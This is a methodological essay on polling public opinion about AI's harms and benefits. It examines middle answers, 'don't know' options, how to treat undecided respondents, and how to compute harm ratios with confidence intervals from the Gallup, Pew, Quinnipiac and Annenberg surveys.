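The main argument for offering a middle answer is that "about equal" is a reasonable view. Without one, people with no preference have to pick a side, which Sturgis and his co-authors call a "forced directional" response. Quinnipiac's figures don't show which of the 34% are convinced optimists and which would have said "equal" if they could.

The main argument against offering a middle answer is that it lets respondents avoid deciding. The psychologist Jon Krosnick calls it "satisficing" when tired or bored respondents settle for an acceptable answer instead of working out their real one. Someone who leans slightly towards "more harm" can choose "equal amounts" instead, while a pollster who leaves out the middle answer records that leaning. People with no opinion may also choose the middle answer to avoid saying "don't know".

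The split-sample experiments can't settle this argument. As Sturgis and colleagues point out, the share of people choosing the middle answer rises by the same amount whether those people have balanced views or lean one way and are avoiding the effort of deciding. To find out which version of the question is better, researchers have to check the answers against something else, such as related opinions or behaviour that the answers should predict.

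In *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity* (2020), Wang and Krosnick used six telephone surveys and found that leaving out the middle answer and making people pick a side reduced the quality of the data. This held for questions that compared two conditions and offered "about equally" as the middle answer, which is the form closest to "equal amounts of harm and good".

Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009), in *Optimal Design of Branching Questions*, let people choose a middle answer and then asked those who did which way they leaned. Moving the leaners out of the middle did not make the answers better at predicting related ones, and grouping them with people who had initially chosen a side weakly made the predictions worse. The researchers concluded that people who had put themselves in the middle "belonged there". Wang and Krosnick found a slight, barely significant improvement from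 a similar follow-up, but only for questions whose middle answer was "neither good nor bad".

Evidence on reliability favours the two-way question. Duane Alwin, whose work Sturgis and his co-authors summarise, compared how consistently people answer scales of different lengths. Three-point scales were clearly less reliable than two-point ones, which he attributed to uncertainty about what the middle meant. Five-point scales were about as reliable as four-point ones, so adding a middle answer did not reduce reliability at that length. This is a reason to prefer Pew's five answers to Gallup's three. People who lean slightly one way can choose Pew's "somewhat negative" or "somewhat positive", which may be part of why only 31% took its middle answer while 52% took Gallup's. Pew also offered "not sure", which will have drawn others away from the middle.

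On balance, a general question about harm and good should include a middle answer. Close to half of the public choose it when a poll offers it, and the studies that checked answers against other evidence mostly support keeping it. A two-way question suits a narrower purpose, such as predicting the vote in a referendum with two options. Even then, the pollster should call the result a forced choice.

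### What people mean by "equal amounts"

Some of the people who choose the middle answer will have weighed the harm against the good and found them roughly equal. But half of the public is unlikely to have done so carefully. Many probably take "equal" to mean "a lot of both," without comparing the amounts.

Others expect more harm than good in some areas of life but not in others. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 64% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in education, but only 45% expected this in health care, so at least 19% must have expected it in education but not in health care. Such a person could honestly answer "equal amounts" when asked about society as a whole.

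A third group chooses the middle because it takes little effort. The published figures don't show how large this group is, but the British surveys weakly suggest that it doesn't make up most of the people who choose the middle. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who said they didn't know fell by two thirds, while the share who chose the middle stayed at 43%. If the middle had consisted mainly of people who hadn't thought about AI, it should have shrunk too, although newcomers could have replaced those who left.

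The wording of the middle answer also affects who chooses it. Höhne and Krebs (2020) explain that "partly/partly" implies that respondents have both positive and negative feelings. Gallup's "equal amounts of harm and good" similarly implies that they expect both. Fox News used "doesn't make much difference" in its April poll, which suits a person who expects little harm or good. Gallup's question has no obvious answer for that person, though they could choose the middle one because no harm and no good are, strictly speaking, equal amounts.

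"Neither agree nor disagree" is vaguer still, because it is also true of someone with no opinion. When Sturgis and his co-authors asked people in Britain why they had chosen a "neither" answer on three little-known issues, most turned out to have no view. They recommend keeping a middle answer but doubt that "neither" is the right label for it. Schuman and Presser's middle answers, which stated an actual position, attracted few people without a view. Offering them reduced the "don't know" share by about two points on average, a drop that could be due to chance. "Equal amounts of harm and good" also states a position, and AI is far more familiar than the issues in the British study, so fewer people without a view probably choose the middle answer to Gallup's question. The problem is larger for the agree-or-disagree item in the 2026 ONS survey, where 37% neither agreed nor disagreed that AI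 would benefit them.

### How to report the result

People who quote these polls often leave out the middle answer. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) gives Monmouth's result as 9% expecting more good and 41% expecting more harm, but omits the 46% who chose the middle answer. Readers can't tell from this whether the other half of the sample chose the middle answer, were undecided or didn't respond. Quoting only one share is riskier. Bentley University, Gallup's partner in the survey, lists a Forbes article that used the 2026 results to show that only 9% of Americans believe AI will do more good than harm. The figure is correct, but anyone who assumes that the other 91% expect more harm will be wrong about 52% of the public.

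A fair summary of Gallup's question needs only one number besides the two in the ratio, the share who chose the middle answer: "39% of Americans say AI does more harm than good and 9% say it does more good than harm, a ratio of 4.3, while 52% say it does equal amounts of both." If there is room only for the ratio, the summary should specify whom it covers, as in "among the 48% who took a side, pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than four to one." A summary of Quinnipiac's question should mention that it offered no middle answer and that 13% gave no opinion.

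Readers should not rank two polls by their harm ratios if only one of them offered a middle answer. Anyone who has to compare them can list all the shares in a table and add the ratio each poll would have if the people who gave the middle answer split evenly between the two sides. For Gallup that ratio is 1.9, close to Quinnipiac's 1.6. The table should label the 1.9 as based on an assumption, because Gallup never asked the 52% who gave the middle answer to choose a side. A pollster who wants a measured figure can run a split-sample experiment, with and without the middle answer, and publish both ratios.

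## Whether to offer "don't know", and who chooses it

In February 2026, 13% of Pew's sample were not sure what effect AI would have on society, and 13% of Quinnipiac's September sample gave no opinion about its effect on their daily lives. In the poll that ABC News reported in October, the answers "bad" and "good" add up to 99%. The polls probably differ in how easy they made it to say "don't know", since it is unlikely that nearly all the Americans who were unsure about AI made up their minds within a month.

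### Two accounts of the answer

Survey researchers disagree about what people mean when they choose "don't know". Krosnick, Holbrook, Berent and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality*, treat it mainly as satisficing, a way to avoid the effort of working out an opinion. In nine experiments from three household surveys, the option appealed most to respondents with the least education and to those who answered secretly instead of telling an interviewer. Offering it left fewer opinions to analyse without improving their quality. On this account, most people who say "don't know" could give a real answer if pollsters didn't offer the option. Many polling organisations have stopped offering it.

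In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no opinion to give. He analysed a study in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

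Answers four years apart matched as well as answers two years apart. They should have matched less well if people had simply been changing their minds. Converse concluded that one group held fixed opinions and nearly everyone else answered at random. This model fitted the data almost perfectly on a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds.

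In the model, a share *s* of respondents have a fixed opinion and the rest toss a coin each time, so the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3, so 70% of respondents would have been guessing on a typical question.

The two accounts imply different effects on a harm ratio when a pollster removes "don't know" from a question. If the people who would have chosen it have opinions much like everyone else's, they split between the two sides in the existing proportion and the ratio stays the same. If they have no opinion and guess, half go to each side and the ratio moves towards 1.

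### An experiment with eight policy questions

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested these predictions in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*. In late 2022 they questioned 4,810 US adults from the online panel Prolific. The sample reflected the population's age, gender and ethnicity but was not a probability sample. The eight questions covered abortion, border security, capital gains tax, the estate tax, infrastructure, the minimum wage, transgender people's military service and vaccine mandates. Each offered "support" and "oppose", and a random half of respondents also saw "don't know" at the bottom of the list. The researchers told everyone they could skip any question.

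Respondents who didn't see "don't know" left only 10 of 19,240 answers blank. Those who did see it chose it or left the answer blank 2,868 times out of 19,240, or 15% of the time. That share ranged from about 6% on the minimum wage to 38.5% on the estate tax.

Average support for the policies was 67.3% without a "don't know" option and 58.8% with one, and on three of the eight questions a majority shrank to less than half. But the option also drew people from the opposing side. Among those who gave an opinion, the balance moved only about one percentage point further from an even split, which could be due to chance. The largest shift was three points, on vaccine mandates. The ratio of average support to average opposition went from 2.1 (67.3/32.7) to 2.2 (58.8/26.3).

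The movement was larger among people who knew little about politics. The survey ended with five factual questions, and 18% of respondents got no more than one right. When these people could say "don't know", they did so 22.5% of the time, compared with 10.7% for people who got four or five right. When they couldn't, their answers to five of the eight questions shifted towards 50–50, by 10 points on the estate tax, 7.2 on abortion and 5.6 on infrastructure. The shift on the minimum wage was small enough to be chance. Well-informed people's answers to these five questions barely changed. On the other three questions, poorly informed people's answers did not shift towards 50–50, perhaps because they relied on a familiar consideration instead of guessing.

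People who were offered "don't know" and didn't use it were surer of their answers than people who weren't offered it, especially on the estate tax. That fits Converse's account, in which the option removes people who would otherwise guess. Krosnick's account gives no particular reason to expect it. One respondent, asked the estate tax question again without the option, wrote to complain that the answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

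Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" guess when that option isn't offered, while the rest have a preference. Of these people, 73% of the poorly informed guess, compared with 4% of the well informed. The estimates assume that people who choose "don't know" despite having a preference split the same way as those who answer. Since 15% of respondents would have said "don't know", about one answer in 18 was a guess.

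### What the option does to a harm ratio

Displaying "don't know" should therefore lower the share expecting harm much more than it changes the ratio. Suppose the poll reported by ABC News had displayed "not sure" and 13% had chosen it, as in Pew's poll, with both sides shrinking by the same proportion. The 57% who called AI bad for society would have fallen to just under 50%, and the 42% who called it good to about 37%. A headline could no longer have said "most Americans", but the ratio would still have been 1.4.

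The ratio is less stable when there are few optimists. The table below shows two imaginary polls without a "don't know" option, and how each would change if 15% of respondents could and did choose it.

| Who chooses "don't know" | Divided public | Lopsided public |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (not offered) | 60/40 = 1.5 | 80/20 = 4.0 |
| Only people with an opinion | 51/34 = 1.5 | 68/17 = 4.0 |
| 37% would otherwise guess | 51.5/33.5 = 1.5 | 69.5/15.5 = 4.5 |
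| All would otherwise guess | 52.5/32.5 = 1.6 | 72.5/12.5 = 5.8 |

A poll that forces everyone to choose will understate a lopsided ratio if many of the undecided know little about the subject, because they will guess. Guessing adds the same number of points to each side, which is a much larger proportional increase for a side with 20% than for one with 80%.

Most people who give an opinion on AI don't seem to be guessing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both its spring and its summer surveys of 2026, and 1,089 of them gave an opinion on AI's impact both times. Their answers in the two surveys had a correlation of 0.64, while random answers would have had one near zero. Reports of how often people had used AI in the past month were hardly more consistent, at 0.66. However, the 0.64 leaves out everyone who was unsure in either survey, so we can't tell from it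 how they would have answered if made to choose.

### When there is also a middle answer

Elkjær and Wlezien's questions had only two sides, but many AI polls also have a middle answer, which people without an opinion can also choose. Pew Research Center's *How adding a ‘Don’t know’ response option can affect cross-national survey results* (2023) describes split-sample experiments in the United States and Australia that show which answers people choose less often when "don't know" is offered.

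In one experiment, researchers asked people how much confidence they had in various world leaders, and let half of them answer that they had never heard of the leader. Without that option, 34% of Americans had "some confidence" in Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, and 42% had "not too much". Offering it lowered these shares by 14 and 17 points respectively. Both fell by about two fifths, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. The shares with a lot of confidence in Modi, or none at all, hardly changed.

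Another experiment asked Australians to compare aspects of China with those of other wealthy countries, on a five-point scale from "the best" to "the worst". Half of the sample could also answer "not sure". In that half, 33% rated Chinese universities as average, compared with 47% in the other half. For Chinese entertainment, the figures were 27% and 40%. The other ratings changed little.

If AI questions behave the same way, "not sure" will mostly draw people from "equal amounts" and from the "somewhat" answers. Only those drawn from the "somewhat" answers affect the ratio of pessimists to optimists, and the effect is small. In Pew's February poll, the "somewhat" answers were 20% negative and 12% positive. If Pew had not displayed "not sure", and the 13% who chose it had split between the two "somewhat" answers in the same proportion, the ratio would have been 48/21, or 2.3, instead of 2.5.

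The effect is bigger if the comparison group includes people who gave the middle answer. In Pew's poll, that ratio was 40/47, or 0.85, but it would have been 40/60, or 0.67, if everyone who was unsure had chosen the middle answer. This version of the ratio is comparable across polls only if they treat "don't know" the same way.

An experiment in Britain had a different result. *Middle alternatives revisited* found that between 69% and 84% of "neither" answers, depending on the issue, came from people hiding the fact that they had no view. The obvious remedy is to show respondents a "don't know" option, and Sturgis and his co-authors tried this in October 2008. Interviewers visited a new sample and gave a random half of them a card that included it. On the performance of the European Commission, showing the option raised "don't know" from 24% to 31%, but "neither" only fell from 25% to 24%.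 The extra "don't knows" came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. On genetically modified food, showing the option changed almost nothing.

The ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied people rose from 2.8 to 3.8 in the European Commission experiment. The rise could be due to chance, because only 76 people in one group and 46 in the other were satisfied, and a ratio becomes unstable when one side is small.

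The British respondents faced an interviewer, which may be why offering "don't know" did not move them out of the middle answer. Sturgis and his colleagues think people say "neither" because they are embarrassed to admit ignorance. In support, they found that 46% of those who hid their lack of a view on the European Commission were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who openly said "don't know". Nearly all of Pew's respondents answered online, without an interviewer. The surveys also differed in their subjects and middle answers, so this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, offering "not sure" will move many people without an opinion out of the middle answer in an online AI poll, but not in a face-to-face one.

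### Volunteered and displayed answers

In a telephone poll, the interviewer usually doesn't read out "don't know" but records it if the respondent says it. Online, people can only choose an answer on the screen or leave the question blank, which they rarely did in the Prolific experiment. Elkjær and Wlezien mention a large collection of surveys, mostly by telephone, in which the median share of "don't know" was about 4%. Their own online respondents gave no answer 0.05% of the time when the screen didn't show "don't know" and 15% of the time when it did. The questions were not the same, but the differences are so large that a poll's undecided share means little unless we know how people could give that answer.

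In Monmouth's 2023 telephone poll, 3% or 4% were undecided, which is typical when respondents have to volunteer "don't know". Quinnipiac's 13% is unusually high for a telephone poll, which makes it more likely that the figure includes people who volunteered an answer like "equal amounts". Only 1% is left over in the ABC News poll, so its question apparently didn't display a "don't know" option.

The undecided share can vary in this way even within one questionnaire. In the spring Annenberg survey, 33% were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI, but 0% were not sure about new data centres in their area. The questionnaire probably displayed "not sure" for some questions and not for others, since it is unlikely that every respondent had a view on local data centres.

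The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Appendix C of Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 report shows that 12% of Americans answered "don't know" to the statement that AI and robots need careful management, compared with 5% of people in the European Union. But YouGov's American respondents answered online, whereas Eurobarometer interviewers visited people at home, so the difference may not mean that Americans were less sure than Europeans.

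Groeneman (2011), in *Some Reflections on “Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls”*, suggests that a pollster may leave out "don't know" if nearly everyone in the sample can be expected to have a view already. By this rule an AI poll should include it, because in Annenberg's summer survey 19% of adults had heard only a little about AI and 5% had heard nothing at all. An online pollster should display "not sure", accept that some people with opinions will choose it, and publish the share of respondents who choose it. Letting people skip the question is not a substitute. On the telephone, the interviewer should at least record "don't know" separately from a volunteered "about equal".

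### Who is undecided about AI

The clearest difference is between people who use AI and people who don't. Annenberg asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years and grouped respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it once, twice or a few times, and heavy users many times or almost every day.

| Use of AI, June–July 2026 | Negative | Positive | Equal | Not sure | Harm ratio |
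|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 9% | 22% | 15% | 6.0 |
| Light | 40% | 14% | 39% | 7% | 2.9 |
| Heavy | 29% | 29% | 37% | 5% | 1.0 |
| All adults | 39% | 18% | 35% | 8% | 2.2 |

Non-users were a fifth of the population but about two fifths of the undecided. The pattern was the same in spring, when 23% of non-users and 5% of heavy users were not sure. The fall from 23% to 15% among non-users could be due to chance, because the two surveys included only 195 and 253 of them.

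Older adults are also more likely to be unsure. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact*, 8% of adults under 30 were not sure about AI's impact on society, compared with 12% of those aged 30 to 64 and 21% of those aged 65 and over. Annenberg found a smaller gap, with 9% of adults under 30 and 12% of the oldest group unsure. Pew's question covered 20 years and Annenberg's ten, and a 70-year-old has more reason to be unsure about the longer period.

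In Pew's 2023 experiment on world leaders, the youngest respondents were among the most likely to choose "don't know", so older people are not simply more inclined to give that answer. Young people are better informed about AI, or at least have heard more about it. In Annenberg's survey, 11% of adults under 30 said they had heard little or nothing about AI, compared with 31% of those aged 65 and over. This suggests that many undecided people say "don't know" about AI because they know little about it, as Converse's account implies.

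Women are more often undecided than men. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* reports that 22% of women and 16% of men were not sure how AI would affect them personally. For education, the best evidence comes from research on other subjects. Krosnick and his co-authors found that the least educated were the most likely to choose "no opinion", and in Pew's experiment on world leaders people without a college degree chose "don't know" more often than graduates. Party makes little difference. In Annenberg's summer survey, 8% of Democrats, 7% of Republicans and 10% of independents were not sure.

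People also move in and out of the undecided group. About 9% of Annenberg's spring sample and 8% of its summer sample were not sure about AI's impact. Among those interviewed twice, 12% lacked an opinion at least once. That share would have been about 9% if the same people had been unsure both times and about 17% if nobody had, so roughly half of those who were unsure in one survey gave an opinion in the other.

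The number of undecided people depends heavily on the subject of the question. Annenberg asked about the first four subjects below in spring and the last two in summer.

| AI's impact over ten years on | Negative | Positive | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US competition with China | 43% | 5% | 30% |
| Household utility costs | 38% | 14% | 26% |
| The economy | 38% | 19% | 17% |
| Medical research | 16% | 57% | 10% |
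| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% | 8% |
| Jobs | 58% | 12% | 7% |

The undecided outnumber the optimists on China, utility costs and privacy. The ratio of pessimists to optimists on these topics could change a lot if the undecided made up their minds, so any report of the ratio should include the undecided share. On China, there are almost nine pessimists and six undecided people for every optimist.

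A large undecided share can also be a sign of an unclear question. Even among heavy users of AI, 27% were not sure about its effect on competition with China. A "positive" impact on competition might mean the United States pulls ahead, or that the rivalry eases. When Fox News asked about US competitiveness with other countries, more voters said AI helps than said it hurts.

### Which way the undecided lean

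Differences between groups give mixed evidence on whether the undecided lean towards harm. Non-users are the most pessimistic group and supply many of the undecided, which suggests a lean towards harm. So do the figures by sex, as Pew's ratio for AI's personal impact was 33/17, or 1.9, among women and 27/29, or 0.9, among men. The figures by age count against it, because the oldest adults are the most often undecided but had a ratio of 2.3 for AI's impact on society, compared with 3.4 for adults under 30.

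Annenberg's table of answers by AI use allows a rough estimate of how the undecided would split. If the undecided in each row split between harm and good as the decided people in that row did, they would include about 2.8 pessimists for every optimist, somewhat more than the 2.2 in the whole sample. But the undecided are so few that adding them would leave the overall ratio at 2.2. The estimate assumes that undecided non-users resemble non-users who have formed a view, and that none of the undecided would choose "equal".

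A better method is to ask the undecided again. Annenberg interviewed people more than once, and dozens moved between "not sure" and an opinion, but its published tables don't show which way they moved. A pollster can also ask a follow-up question straight away. Sturgis and his co-authors asked people who said "neither" whether they had no opinion or one "right in the middle". A pollster could ask people who are not sure about AI whether they haven't thought about it or have thought about it and find the outcome too hard to predict, and then which way they lean, if at all. The pollster should report the leaners separately, because people who have only just picked a side are more likely to have guessed.

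## Calculating the ratio and its uncertainty

Few pollsters ask undecided respondents which way they lean, so anyone who calculates a harm ratio from published figures has to decide how to count the undecided respondents. The calculation uses the shares of people who expect harm (*h*), who are optimists (*g*) and who are undecided (*u*). In the poll that Quinnipiac University published in September 2026, *h* was 53%, *g* was 34% and *u* was 13%.

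Some writers drop the undecided and recalculate the percentages among people who gave an opinion. Both shares then rise, because the divisor is 87% of the sample instead of all of it. Quinnipiac's 53% becomes 53/87, or 61%, and its 34% becomes 39%. The ratio stays at 1.56, because the new divisor cancels out:

[*h*/(*h* + *g*)] ÷ [*g*/(*h* + *g*)] = *h*/*g*

*A Review and Proposal for a New Measure of Poll Accuracy* (Martin, Traugott and Kennedy, 2005) uses this property to compare election polls whose pollsters treated undecided voters differently. In one example, a poll of 900 people before Alabama's 2002 election for governor, 45% chose the Republican, 39% the Democrat and 16% neither. The ratio of Republican to Democratic supporters is 1.15 whether you divide the numbers of people (405 and 351), their shares of the whole sample, or their shares of those who chose either candidate.

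### Assigning the undecided to a side

An analyst can assign the undecided to the two sides instead of dropping them. The table shows the options for Quinnipiac's poll and for the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues at Pew. It leaves the 31% of Pew's respondents who gave the middle answer unassigned.

| What happens to the undecided | Formula | Quinnipiac (53, 34, 13) | Pew (40, 16, 13) |
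|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped, or divided in proportion | *h*/*g* | 1.56 | 2.50 |
| Split evenly | (*h* + *u*/2)/(*g* + *u*/2) | 1.47 | 2.07 |
| All become optimists | *h*/(*g* + *u*) | 1.13 | 1.38 |
| All expect harm | (*h* + *u*)/*g* | 1.94 | 3.31 |

Dividing the undecided between the two sides in proportion to their size gives the same ratio as dropping them, because both sides grow by the same factor. Splitting them evenly moves the ratio towards 1, as guessing does. Both polls have 13% undecided, but the effect is larger in Pew's because the extra 6.5 points raise its share of optimists by about two fifths, from 16% to 22.5%, and Quinnipiac's by about one fifth, from 34% to 40.5%.

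The last two rows are the limits. However the undecided divide, the ratio cannot fall outside them.

Martin and colleagues think research on "don't know" answers mostly supports a proportional division. The experiment by Elkjær and Wlezien, in which more than a third of people who would have said "don't know" guessed when they had to answer, suggests that this is only roughly right. An even split has a different justification. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, ask which estimate is safest for a pollster who knows nothing about the people whose answers are missing. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share expecting harm would be between 53% and 66% if everyone took a side. An even split gives the midpoint, 59.5%, which can't be wrong by more than 6.5 points. Dropping the undecided gives 60.9%, which could be wrong by as much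 as 7.9.

The midpoint protects against the worst case, but it isn't a prediction that the undecided would split evenly. An analyst who knows something about the undecided can narrow the limits. If it is safe to assume that between 30% and 70% of them would choose harm, the ratio lies between 1.32 and 1.64 for Quinnipiac and between 1.75 and 2.47 for Pew. Dropping the undecided has the same effect as dividing them in proportion to the other answers, which is a strong assumption when a poll is lopsided. For Pew, it puts 71% of them on the side of harm, so the reported ratio of 2.5 falls just outside the new limits.

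Dominitz and Manski focus mainly on people who never take part in a poll. They calculate what a *New York Times* and Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, with a response rate of about 1.4%, could show about support for Donald Trump if nobody assumed anything about non-respondents. They get 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points. If between 30% and 70% of the non-respondents supported Trump, the error would fall to 19.7 points. Limits calculated without assumptions are useful for a group of 13%, but not for the roughly 97% of people who drop out between Pew's first letter and a completed survey. Every published harm ratio relies on the assumption that, after weighting, those people resemble the ones who answered.

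### When the undecided could reverse the order

If all the undecided became optimists, the optimists would total *g* + *u*. The undecided can therefore make optimists outnumber pessimists only if *u* exceeds *h* − *g*, the net difference.

In April 2025, Quinnipiac University found that 44% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 38% expected more good than harm, and 18% gave no opinion. The ratio was 1.16, but it would have been 0.79 if all the undecided had expected more good, and 1.63 if they had all expected more harm. The undecided could have reversed the order because the difference was only 6 points. They were too few to do so in March 2026, when the figures were 55%, 34% and 11%, and in September 2026, when the difference was 19 points and 13% were undecided.

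It also helps to know how one-sided the undecided would have to be. The two sides tie when the optimists' share of the undecided is

½ × [1 + (*h* − *g*)/*u*]

For April 2025 this is ½ × (1 + 6/18), or two thirds. The optimists would have led only if more than two thirds of the undecided had chosen "more good", which is possible but would have required a strong lean. Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll found a much closer result for health care, with 45% expecting more harm, 43% more good and 12% giving no opinion. The optimists would have drawn level if 58% of the undecided had chosen "more good", so that result is too close to support the claim that the public expects harm to health care.

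When a question has a middle answer, the rule applies only to the undecided. In Pew's survey, the 13% who were undecided could not close the 24-point gap even if they all joined the smaller side. The undecided and the middle group together make up 44%, which is enough to close it.

### Sampling error

Both shares in the ratio vary by chance, and they tend to vary in opposite directions because someone who answers "harm" can't also answer "good".

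The calculation is easiest with natural logarithms, which turn a ratio into a difference: ln(*h*/*g*) = ln *h* − ln *g*. On a log scale, ratios of 2 and ½ are also equally far from 1, so either group can be the numerator. The steps below are for a simple random sample of *n* people, with *h* and *g* written as fractions (0.42 instead of 42%).

1. The variance of *h* is *h*(1 − *h*)/*n*, and the variance of *g* is *g*(1 − *g*)/*n*.
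2. The covariance of the two, which measures how they vary together, is −*hg*/*n*. It is negative because extra pessimists in the sample leave less room for optimists.
3. A small error in *h* changes ln *h* by that error divided by *h*. The variance of ln *h* is therefore about (1 − *h*)/(*hn*), and that of ln *g* about (1 − *g*)/(*gn*). Statisticians call this approximation the delta method.
4. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Dividing the covariance by *hg* gives −1/*n*, so subtracting it twice adds 2/*n*. The total is (1/*h* − 1 + 1/*g* − 1 + 2)/*n*, which simplifies to (1/*h* + 1/*g*)/*n*.

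Multiplying by the design effect *D* allows for the precision lost through weighting, and the square root gives the standard error:

standard error of ln(*h*/*g*) = √[*D*(1/*h* + 1/*g*)/*n*]

The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by *k* to the ratio multiplied by *k*, where *k* is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of 1.96 times the standard error.

Martin and colleagues give the formula 1/(*Nrd*), where *N* counts only the people who chose a side and *r* and *d* are the two sides' shares of *N*. It looks different but produces the same variance before the design effect. *Quantifying Treatment Effects* (2024) also takes the logarithm of a ratio and converts the interval back, but its ratio compares two separate groups of people, such as patients who did and did not receive a drug. The covariance is zero there, so the variance formula has no 2/*n* term. Anyone who enters *h* and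 *g* into an online calculator for such "risk ratios" will therefore get an interval that is too narrow.

### A worked example

Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 US adults what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. Forty-two percent said negative, 17% said positive, 32% said equally negative and positive, and 9% were not sure. The survey's design effect was 1.68.

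- The ratio is 42/17 = 2.47, or 2.5.
- 1/0.42 + 1/0.17 = 2.38 + 5.88 = 8.26.
- 1.68 × 8.26/1,330 = 0.0104, and its square root is 0.102.
- 1.96 × 0.102 = 0.200, and *e* to the power of 0.200 is 1.22.
- The interval runs from 2.47/1.22 to 2.47 × 1.22, or from about 2.0 to 3.0.

The optimists are 17% of the sample but contribute 5.88 of the 8.26, or about 70% of the uncertainty. Leaving out the design effect would have given an interval of 2.1 to 2.9, and so would using the formula for risk ratios, even with the design effect included.

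Many pollsters don't publish *D*, but readers can calculate it if the margin of error includes it. The usual margin for a whole sample is 0.98 × √(*D*/*n*), so *D* = *n* × (margin/0.98)². Quinnipiac's March 2026 release gives 1,397 respondents and a margin of 3.3 points "including the design effect", which makes *D* about 1.6. Its April 2025 release gives 1,562 respondents and a margin of 2.5 points, which makes *D* 1.0, and doesn't mention the design effect. The pollster almost certainly left it out, which made the older poll look more precise than it was, because a weighted telephone poll is very unlikely to be as precise as a simple random sample.

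The next table shows sampling error beside the limits set by undecided respondents. Quinnipiac's September poll had 1,202 respondents, according to *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The poll's design effect is assumed to be the same as in March. For Pew, a margin of error of 1.6 points with 5,119 respondents implies a *D* of about 1.4.

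| Poll | Harm ratio (optimists) | 95% interval from sampling | Limits from the undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 1.6 to 3.0 |
| Pew, February 2026 | 2.5 | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.4 to 3.3 |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.8 | 1.1 to 1.9 |

Pew's sample is almost four times as large as Annenberg's, and its sampling interval is less than half as wide. But its limits are wider because more of its respondents were undecided, and interviewing more people would not have narrowed those limits. Dominitz and Manski make the same point about non-response.

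The two kinds of uncertainty can also add up. If every undecided person in Quinnipiac's September poll were an optimist, the ratio would be 1.13, and the sampling interval around that figure would start at 0.98. The rule about reversing the order doesn't account for sampling error, so a net difference only slightly larger than *u* doesn't establish which group is larger.

When two polls are separate, the standard error of the difference between the logarithms of their ratios is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's ratio was 2.5 in the spring and 2.2 in the summer, so the spring ratio was 1.14 times the summer one. The 95% interval for that figure runs from about 0.9 to 1.5, which includes 1, so chance could explain the drop. This interval is probably too wide, because most respondents were the same people both times and, as the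 Center points out, their answers in the two polls tended to agree.

The formulas with *D* are approximations for readers who have only the published figures. The design effect varies from question to question, so a pollster with the raw data should use statistical software to calculate the error from the weights and the sample design.

### Why a small share of optimists makes the ratio unstable

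Gallup reported 39% for more harm and 9% for more good, a ratio of 4.3. Before rounding, the 39% could have been anywhere from 38.5% to 39.5% and the 9% from 8.5% to 9.5%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 4.1 (38.5/9.5) to 4.6 (39.5/8.5) from rounding alone. The same calculation for Quinnipiac's 53/34 gives 1.5 to 1.6.

The ratio is also far more sensitive to a one-point change in the share of optimists than to the same change in the share expecting harm. If Gallup's optimists fell from 9% to 8%, the ratio would rise from 4.3 to 4.9. If the share expecting harm rose from 39% to 40%, the ratio would rise only to 4.4. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 3,270 interviews, the interval would be about 3.8 to 4.9 even if weighting had not reduced Gallup's precision, and 3.7 to 5.1 with a design effect like Annenberg's.

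Adding rounded percentages can create a further rounding error. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports 7% "very positive" answers and 11% "somewhat positive" ones, but a total of 17%. The total is right, because the centre added the unrounded figures and rounded once. Adding 7 and 11 gives 18%, and a ratio of 2.3 rather than 2.5. The separate figures also allow a better estimate, because they cannot add up to less than 17.0%, and the total must be below 17.5% to round to 17%. The centre's August report gives the negative share as 41.9%, so the ratio was between 2.39 and 2.47.

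Attitude questions with few positive answers have the same problem. In the polls by Pew Research Center (2026), 50% of people were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 10% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of 5.0. A year later the shares were 52% and 9%, a ratio of 5.8. Neither share changed by more than chance could explain, but the ratio rose by 16%, which could be mistaken for a real change in mood. Three quarters of that rise comes from the one-point drop in the share who were more excited.

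The ratio is even less certain for subgroups. In its first report on its spring survey, Annenberg counted 115 independents, of whom 52% expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one. The ratio was 3.3, with an interval from 1.7 to 6.4 if the design effect was the same as for the full sample. The August report on the same survey used a wider definition of independents, which added people who had not named a party. This brought the group to 162, of whom 42% expected a negative impact and 19% a positive one, a ratio of 2.2.

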